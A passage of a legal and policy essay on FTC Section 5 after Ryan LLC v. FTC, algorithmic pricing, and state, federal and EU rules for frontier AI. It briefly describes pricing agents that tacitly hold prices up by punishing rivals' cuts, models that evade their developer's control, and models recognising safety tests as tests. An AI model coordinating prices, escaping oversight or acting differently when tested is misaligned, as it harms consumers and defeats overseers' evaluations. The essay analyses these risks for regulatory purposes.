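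Three federal trial judges considered the FTC's non-compete rule in the summer of 2024 and reached different conclusions. In Pennsylvania, Kelley Hodge thought the FTC probably had the power to issue the rule and declined to block it. In Florida, Timothy Corrigan thought the agency could probably make some competition rules but needed clear authorization from Congress for one this large. He blocked it only for the company that had sued. In Texas, Ada Brown ruled on August 20 in Ryan LLC v. FTC that Section 6(g) lets the agency organize its own work but not make binding competition rules. She also found the ban too broad for the evidence behind it, and she set it aside for the whole country about two weeks before it would have taken effect.

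Brown and Corrigan both ruled against the FTC, but Brown's reading is more restrictive and did not need the major-questions doctrine. A smaller rule might have satisfied Corrigan, but if Brown is right, the FTC cannot make a binding competition rule of any size.

The FTC appealed, but under new leadership it withdrew its appeals in September 2025 and accepted the ruling. As a result, no appeals court has chosen among the three readings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), treats the question as closed and calls the 1973 precedent "questionable". The Chamber is a business lobby that had joined the Texas suit, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the FTC is not contesting the point either.

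The Ethyl judges wanted the FTC to tell companies in advance what was unfair, and a published rule is the most obvious way to do that. Harrington's proposed list of forbidden pricing rules would also work best in that form. But after Ryan, the FTC can make its published views binding only through individual cases.

### Two statements of what is unfair

The FTC published no general account of unfair methods of competition until 2015, when it adopted a one-page statement with bipartisan support. It withdrew that statement in July 2021, soon after Lina Khan became chair, and issued a 16-page replacement in November 2022.

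| | 2015 statement | 2022 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Conduct that breaks the antitrust laws, offends their spirit or could grow into a violation | Also conduct that is "coercive, exploitative" or abusive, or otherwise tends to harm competitive conditions |
| Effect | The conduct causes or is likely to cause harm to competition | A tendency to harm competitive conditions is enough |
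| Purpose | Not mentioned as a requirement | One factor that may be relevant |
| Business reasons | The FTC takes them into account | The company must prove them, and they count for less when the conduct is plainly unfair |

Neither the FTC's 2015 statement nor its 2022 statement requires intent. Under the 2015 statement, the FTC could in principle have pursued the two shops if it showed that their software probably raised prices and that the benefits did not outweigh this harm. The statements differ more in the proof they require. Christine Wilson, the commissioner who dissented from the 2022 statement, objected that the FTC no longer had to show actual effects or market power. She added that a harmful tendency could come from a company's conduct combined with that of others.

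The two shops cause harm through their combined conduct, since neither agent could hold the price at $12 alone. The 2022 statement therefore fits emergent pricing better than any earlier account of Section 5. It even lists practices that facilitate tacit coordination, the theory on which the FTC lost the Ethyl case. But the commissioners left out the theory that failed against the cereal makers, because a market's concentration is not by itself a "method" of competition.

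The Chamber mainly criticizes the commissioners for repeating the faults that courts found in the 1980s. It argues that words like "exploitative" give businesses no test they can apply and put almost no limit on the agency. This is a fair objection to the list of adjectives. The Chamber does not favor the 2015 statement either, which it considers principled but too vague to help anyone comply. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen, who dissented from that statement, had asked how a framework "similar to the rule of reason" would differ from the rule of reason itself. Her question went unanswered because the FTC never brought a standalone case that relied on the statement.

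The 2022 statement was still in effect in April 2026, although Republicans had controlled the FTC for more than a year. The agency had also kept using some of the statement's ideas. In 2024 it charged three pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers and employers, with favouring medicines that had high list prices and large rebates. The companies asked for a dismissal in August 2025, arguing that Khan's statement was not law. One of them, Express Scripts, then settled.

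The law firm Axinn notes in *The Curtain Rises Again On FTC Act Section 5* (2026) that the complaint alleged neither collusion nor monopolization, and that the Republican commissioners kept its theory. A settlement with a pet cremation company over non-compete clauses was similar. Axinn concludes that the FTC is actively using Section 5 again, but that appeals courts are not reviewing how. Companies therefore learn what the agency will demand in a settlement, but not whether a court would uphold the demand.

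### The Amazon case

The FTC's suit over Amazon's Project Nessie may produce a ruling on a standalone Section 5 claim. In its complaint, the FTC calls the tool a "covert operation" and alleges that Amazon developed it over roughly a decade, switched it off at times to avoid attention, and used it to earn more than a billion dollars in extra profit. Judge Chun let this part of the suit proceed in September 2024. By one law firm's count, it was the first standalone Section 5 claim to survive in federal court in over forty years.

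Because the FTC alleges a purpose, Chun's ruling has no bearing on harm that nobody intended. Amazon has said that it meant Nessie to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it dropped the tool years ago. The trial will therefore be largely about what Amazon was trying to do. Schwartz notes that the FTC accuses only Amazon of an anticompetitive aim, and that the other stores' software merely followed. If that software followed price increases readily enough, he argues, prices could have risen whatever Amazon had designed. The FTC could then have alleged the same harm, but not an anticompetitive purpose.

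In *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, FTC chairman Ferguson (2026) said he expected a trial in 2027, four years after the agency sued. He used the case as an example of how long competition suits take.

The choice of court also matters. A large company can appeal a Commission order to the Second Circuit, which decided Ethyl. The FTC sued Amazon in a federal court in Seattle, so an appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which left open in the plywood case whether a proven effect might be enough. The FTC could also bring a future case against unintended harm in a federal court in that circuit. But the trial judge would then find the facts, so the FTC would lose the deference that appeals courts give to its own findings. It may also have to sue quickly, because sellers replace their software often and the Third Circuit held in 2019 that the FTC can sue in federal court only over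 conduct that is under way or about to occur.

### An agency under the president

Until 2026 the FTC Act allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any such cause. At the end of June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that he could, overturning a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies. On the same day it held that the president could not dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors. Techdirt attributed the difference to fear of economic chaos.

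The Slaughter ruling weakens an argument for reading Section 5 broadly, though it does not change the section's words. In 2022 the commissioners wrote that Congress meant courts to defer to the FTC "as an independent, expert agency". Loper Bright has since removed the duty to defer, and Slaughter has removed the legal protection for the agency's independence.

Agencies still have their expertise, and it can still matter in court. At an August conference, summarised in the American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), former FTC chairman William Kovacic recalled that many people had expected the Fifth Circuit to reject the agency's findings in a merger case against the gene-sequencing company Illumina. The court accepted them. Kovacic warned that the FTC's standing with appeals courts depends on their trust in its professional judgment, and that presidents could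 destroy that trust by dismissing commissioners who disagree with them. He also thought that presidents might see this risk and rarely use their power to dismiss commissioners.

Other speakers thought the damage was smaller. Ohlhausen said the agency's good habits came more from custom than from legal protection, and Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC policy director, pointed out that many agencies work well under officials the president can dismiss. But the FTC also judges its own cases, and Joshua Sarnoff, a law professor, argued that companies may now object that a tribunal under the president's control cannot give them a fair hearing. He expected such cases to move to the ordinary courts.

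### Personalized pricing and Meador's proposal

On August 19, 2026, the FTC published *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*. Personalized pricing means using data about a customer to set that customer's price. A hotel might charge more because data suggest that a guest is travelling to a funeral, or a ride company might charge more because the passenger doesn't have a competitor's app. The commissioners wrote that Congress had not given them authority to prohibit the practice "in all circumstances", but they proposed to act against companies that hide it when customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price.

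The commissioners relied on the other half of Section 5, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts. Under Congress's definition, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The definition does not mention purpose, so it suits unintended harm better than the Ethyl standard does. But they used it only to argue for disclosure, and took no position on whether personalized pricing can be unfair when customers know about it.

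Disclosure would do little for customers of the two shops. The shops' pricing agents use no personal data and show everyone the same price, and a notice that software set the price would not lead anyone to a cheaper shop. The FTC could argue that a $2 overcharge is an injury that customers cannot avoid. A court would probably ask, as Turner did, how the agency knew the right price.

The commissioners did not discuss whether personalized pricing could be an unfair method of competition. Ferguson had explained in March that he preferred consumer protection cases because they are cheaper and quicker than competition cases, and the FTC can often recover money for the victims. Some critics want more than disclosure. TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026) quotes Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust campaign group, calling the proposal "not nearly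 enough". Maryland's legislature, which does not depend on a 1914 statute for its authority, has prohibited algorithms from changing food prices for individual shoppers. From the other side, Palomarez (2026), in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg*, attacked the plan as more of Khan's business regulation. The plan was still only a proposal when he wrote in October.

Less than four weeks after the FTC published its proposal, Commissioner Mark Meador, a Republican, argued in a speech that the agency should be more ambitious and bring difficult cases about new market practices, so that the rulings would make the law clearer (Keith, 2026, *FTC’s Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*). He said that the agency had spent its effort defending its independence and had favoured cases with "comparatively clear paths to victory", so it had never worked out when a competitive practice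 violates Section 5.

He also wants the FTC to make more use of its power to demand information from whole industries. By his count, its studies helped bring about at least 15 acts of Congress between 1918 and 1998. For pricing software, this may be the more useful half of his proposal. The FTC could collect many sellers' programs and logs without first alleging that any had broken the law, and Congress could act on the findings.

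### Whether to revive Section 5

The best argument for a revival is the text of the statute. Loper Bright requires judges to read the law for themselves, and Section 5 contains no requirement of oppressiveness or purpose, which the Ethyl judges added. Loper Bright also left standing the Supreme Court's broad reading of Section 5 in the cement case and its 1972 ruling, in a case about trading stamps, that the FTC could look beyond the antitrust laws. The consequences for companies are mild, as Judge Lumbard pointed out in Ethyl. If the FTC never litigates, nobody will learn whether Ethyl is still good law, and harm of the kind the two shops cause will stay legal by default.

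The opposing argument is that vague statutes give companies too little warning and officials too much power, and it has grown stronger since 1984. The FTC has replaced its account of unfairness with a very different one, and lawyers at Wiley, writing in Law360 (*FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*), expect presidential control to make enforcement follow elections more closely. A company could then face a new meaning of "unfair" every four years. A vague law also makes it easier to hide favours to special interests. In *Antitrust Policy After Trump*, Hovenkamp (2026), who has defended a broad Section 5 in the past, accuses both recent administrations of protecting such interests and complains that presidents interfere in antitrust cases for political reasons.

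The Chamber's own remedy partly answers this objection. The Chamber wants the FTC to name each practice it means to challenge, explain the legal and economic case against that practice, state the market conditions in which it would act, and invite comments before acting. The FTC could do this for software that punishes a rival's price cuts. It could publish a test, give sellers time to run it, and then sue a seller whose software failed and who changed nothing, using evidence from reruns that the punishment had raised prices.

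Such a case would involve one practice and one defendant, so the major-questions doctrine would be a weaker defence than it was against the non-compete rule. The FTC would still have to meet the Ethyl standard. If it lost, that would be a fourth appellate defeat, this time without any promise of judicial deference. Congress could avoid this risk by enacting the prohibition itself.

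## Rules written so that intent does not matter

If Congress prohibited software that punishes price cuts, it would have precedents for regulating harm without regard to intent. Federal agencies have enforced such rules for decades, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have recently written several for algorithms and AI. These rules help to show whether the lack of intent was why the FTC lost.

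### The consumer half of Section 5

In December 1980, the year the FTC lost the plywood and airline guide cases, its five commissioners wrote to two senators who had asked about unfairness in consumer cases. Their letter covered only "unfair acts or practices", not unfair methods of competition. It explained that consumer injury alone could make a practice unfair if the injury passed three tests, which still define unfairness in consumer cases (FTC, 1980).

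The injury must be substantial, which usually means that people lose money or face a risk to their health. A small loss counts if many people suffer it, but hurt feelings ordinarily do not. The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. The commissioners noted that people could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product, but did not expect them to do so. Finally, the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury. In this comparison, the commissioners also counted the costs of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

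Since 1964 the FTC had also considered whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". The commissioners now dropped this as a separate ground because they had never relied on it alone and had found that truly unscrupulous conduct almost always injured consumers. Four years later, the Ethyl judges required "indicia of oppressiveness" under the other half of the same section.

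Congress wrote the three tests into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it meets all three, and it may not base that finding mainly on public policy. The agency bears the burden of proof but does not have to prove intent.

Courts have accepted rules under which intent does not matter. Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole customers' card details, and the FTC sued Wyndham for poor security. The company argued that it had not behaved unscrupulously and had not had fair warning of what security the law required. The Third Circuit rejected both arguments in 2015. It reasoned that Wyndham had fair warning if it could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair under the statute. The Ethyl judges had expected the FTC to do much more to define its standard, but they were interpreting a word that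 Congress had not defined.

Unfairness therefore did not depend on intent. But intent is easier to leave out in consumer cases, because it is usually clear what would have happened without the practice. The commissioners gave the example of a furnace company whose salesmen took customers' furnaces apart and would not reassemble them until the customers bought something. Without the practice, the customers would have had working furnaces. In the plywood and Ethyl cases, the FTC had to work out what the price would have been. None of the letter's examples is simply a price that was too high, and the commissioners expected shoppers to deal with high prices by looking elsewhere.

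### Rite Aid's cameras

In December 2023 the FTC applied the consumer test to a careless use of AI. According to its complaint, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The software compared customers' faces with a database of images, many of poor quality, and alerted staff to matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. Over five days, more than 130 stores in cities from New York to Seattle received over 900 alerts for matches to a single image.

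The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, monitored its errors afterwards, or trained its staff properly. It did not allege that the company wanted to accuse innocent people. Customers could not avoid the harm because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The order banned it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If the company uses other automated systems of this kind, it must test them, tell people when it acts against them because of an alert, and stop using any whose risks it cannot control.

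The Rite Aid case is a good model for unintended harm from AI because the FTC focused on what a careful company would have checked. But the case was settled, so no court decided whether being wrongly followed or searched is a substantial injury, and the 1980 letter had been cautious about emotional harm. An order that requires a careful process can also be too vague. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit set aside an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. The Rite Aid order is much more specific about the safeguards it requires.

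### The benzene rule

Workplace safety law shows what an agency may still have to prove when intent is irrelevant. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers exposed to far more than ten parts per million. Under its general policy for substances that cause cancer, OSHA set the lowest limit the industry could meet unless a safe level had been shown.

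In July 1980 the Supreme Court set the rule aside in a case between a union federation and the American Petroleum Institute. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers facing a "significant" risk. As a guide, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour significant.

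Justice William Rehnquist provided the fifth vote on a different ground, that Congress had given OSHA too much power without guidance. The four dissenters objected that the statute contained no such requirement, and that the agency would be unable to act when the science was uncertain.

OSHA then estimated that if 1,000 workers breathed ten parts per million throughout a 45-year career, about 95 would die of leukaemia as a result, compared with about 10 at one part per million. Both risks were well above one in a thousand. In 1987 the agency reissued the limit of one part per million, which is still in force.

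OSHA lost the benzene case for much the same reason that the FTC lost the plywood case, although employers' intent was not at issue. Both agencies had reasoned from a general theory of harm to the particular case. OSHA was able to fix the problem with better evidence, but that took seven years. A federal agency that required sellers to test their pricing software might have to produce similar evidence, depending on its statute. It would then need to estimate how often untested software raises prices in real markets, which it could not do from laboratory experiments alone.

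### Two state laws on pricing software

California's *AB 325* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data, secret or not, to influence a price. Using or distributing such an algorithm is not unlawful in itself, but it becomes unlawful as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price.

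According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have made a distributor liable if it intended several firms to set prices with the algorithm, while a user's liability would have depended on what it knew or should have known. The enacted text dropped this language but restored the requirement of an agreement, which can be harder to prove than what a company should have known.

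The main change is that a complaint under California's antitrust law now has to make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, summarise the law as prohibiting the same conduct with a lower pleading standard. That will help plaintiffs to obtain a company's documents, but they must still prove an agreement at trial. The ban on coercion does not require an agreement, but the legislature did not define coercion, so it is unclear whether a marketplace coerces sellers by ranking them lower in its search results when they refuse its recommended price.

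The law would not apply to the two shops that charge $12, because each uses its own agent. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* confirms that the law does not affect a business's own pricing tool.

New York's law on rents, in force since December 15, 2025, comes much closer to a rule that does not depend on proof of agreement or effect. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data, and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets a rent based on such a recommendation counts as having made an unlawful agreement. Nobody has to prove that the landlord communicated with another landlord, or that the rent went up.

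The law therefore keeps the word "agreement" but gives it a new meaning. It also brings back a mental-state requirement, though this apparently concerns what the landlord knew about the software, not what the landlord hoped to achieve. The definition does not require the software to have more than one user, and it does not exclude published rents. It could arguably cover two landlords who each train a private agent on their competitors' advertisements, which would make it one of the few laws that apply to a case like that of the two shops.

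RealPage, whose software recommends rents, sued New York over that part of the law, and on September 29, 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it against landlords. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that she treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the Constitution partly protects. A state that restricts commercial speech must show that the restriction reasonably fits its goal. Caproni called the decision a "close call", and according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. The attorney general has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request.

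A disclosure rule did better in the same court. New York requires businesses that set prices with customers' personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* reports that a judge dismissed a free-speech challenge to the rule in October 2025. States may find it easier to make companies disclose that they use pricing software than to stop anyone from following the software's recommendations.

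The injunction is also a problem for reformers who want to avoid the question of agreement. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, argues that lawyers have wrongly analysed pricing systems as if they were people colluding. Chen would regulate how the systems are built, including the data they use and the companies that supply them. New York's definition of a coordinating function is a rule of roughly this type. If other courts adopt Caproni's reasoning, a state that no longer has to prove a conspiracy may have to justify a restriction on speech instead.

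### Laws that apply to the largest models

Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general models, mostly depend on size. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and has stricter rules for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds from January 2027. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 calculations to train.

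Regulators do not have to show that a particular model is dangerous before these duties apply. The legislators have in effect made the finding that OSHA failed to make, and a company can tell in advance whether it is covered. In the EU, the burden shifts to the developer, which must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold and may try to show that its model is an exception.

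| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a detailed safety plan and follow it | Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
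| State of mind | Good-faith, reasonable false statements exempt | Good-faith, reasonable false statements exempt | Fines only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The EU can fine a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue up to $900 million, three hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. But the European Commission, which has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, must find that the developer was at least negligent. The attorneys general of California and New York only have to prove that a large developer missed a deadline or departed from its plan.

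Intent still enters some AI rules through their definition of harm. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

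Most of those crimes require a guilty mind. A court would have to decide whether to look for something like one in the model, which raises the same difficulty as asking whether two pricing programs can agree. Ordinary failures fall outside the definition. Suppose a model writes a hospital chain's treatment program, as the teams of agents did in the sepsis experiment, and 60 patients die because the program misses their infections. The deaths would not count as a catastrophe under either state's law, because a human programmer who made that mistake might be negligent but would not be a murderer, and the model did not evade anyone's control. The developer would probably have to report the deaths in the EU, where the definition of a serious incident includes any death that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to.

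Reporting duties also depend on what a developer knows. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that does not look for incidents has less to report. New York partly closes this gap, because its 72-hour deadline can also start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened.

Both states considered stricter laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces SB 53 to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate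 specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Ethyl judges had made essentially the same complaint about fair warning. The amendments she signed in March 2026 dropped the ban, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. The final law also does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

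### Duties on process and liability for outcomes

A legislature can require a company to test, report and follow a plan, or it can make the company pay for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when the company knows more about its risks than the regulator does, because the company can then choose the cheapest precaution. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

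Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $25 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $1 million, so a developer concerned only about lawsuits would not pay for it.

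Neither approach requires proof of intent. From December 9, 2026, a revised EU directive requires member states to make software developers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The injured person must show a defect, the damage and a causal link, though courts may presume some of this when the technology is too complex to explain. The directive covers injury and property damage but not overcharges, so customers of the two shops could not use it.

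A company can fulfil duties on process while the harm continues. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including how it decides which capabilities are dangerous. The developer could set its thresholds for dangerous capabilities so high that no model reaches them, publish them, follow them and break no rule. Because a developer can be punished for breaking its own plan, it also has a reason to promise little. It can weaken the plan later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

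The best reply is that duties on process produce the evidence needed to enforce other laws. The FTC could not reconstruct plywood prices, and the customers of the two shops would be unable to see what the pricing agents had learned. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, may not make misleading statements about them, and must keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years. The RAISE Act does not give private parties a right to sue, but it preserves their remedies under other laws. An injured person suing under those laws could cite a developer's own plan as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

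There is also some evidence that planning requirements reduce harm. In the 1990s several American states required factories to make plans for reducing toxic waste, but not to carry them out. Lori Bennear compared factories in states with and without this requirement in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), and found that toxic releases fell more where planning was compulsory. However, a factory manager who looks for waste may find savings that partly pay for the plan, whereas a developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a profitable product, and a shop that discovers that its software keeps prices high gains nothing by fixing it.

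For that reason, duties on process seem more promising for accidents that also hurt the company than for harms from which it profits. Pricing software can cause the second kind of harm, so a legislature that wants to address it would probably also need an outcome rule, such as a maximum score on a published test.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both types of rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, also from 2025, would have courts presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. The two shops share no information, so the presumption would not apply to them.

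Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating its own draft AI safety bill in Congress when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that evaluate models would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

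Under Anthropic's draft, the government would not have to prove intent, but it would face a heavier burden than OSHA did with benzene. OSHA could make the finding of risk itself, and judges would ask only whether substantial evidence supported it. It could also act on a danger that took decades to appear. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, using tests that the model might recognise as tests. When nobody designed the behaviour, the clearest proof of imminent risk may be an accident that has already happened.

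A high standard is easier to defend for an order that blocks a product than for a duty to test it. A blocking order could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the FTC commissioners who refused to break up the cereal makers worried about mistakes on that scale. Anthropic could answer its critics by keeping the high standard for blocking orders and adding a lower one for milder measures, such as further tests or a limited release.

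The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Until then, it is unclear how much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive.
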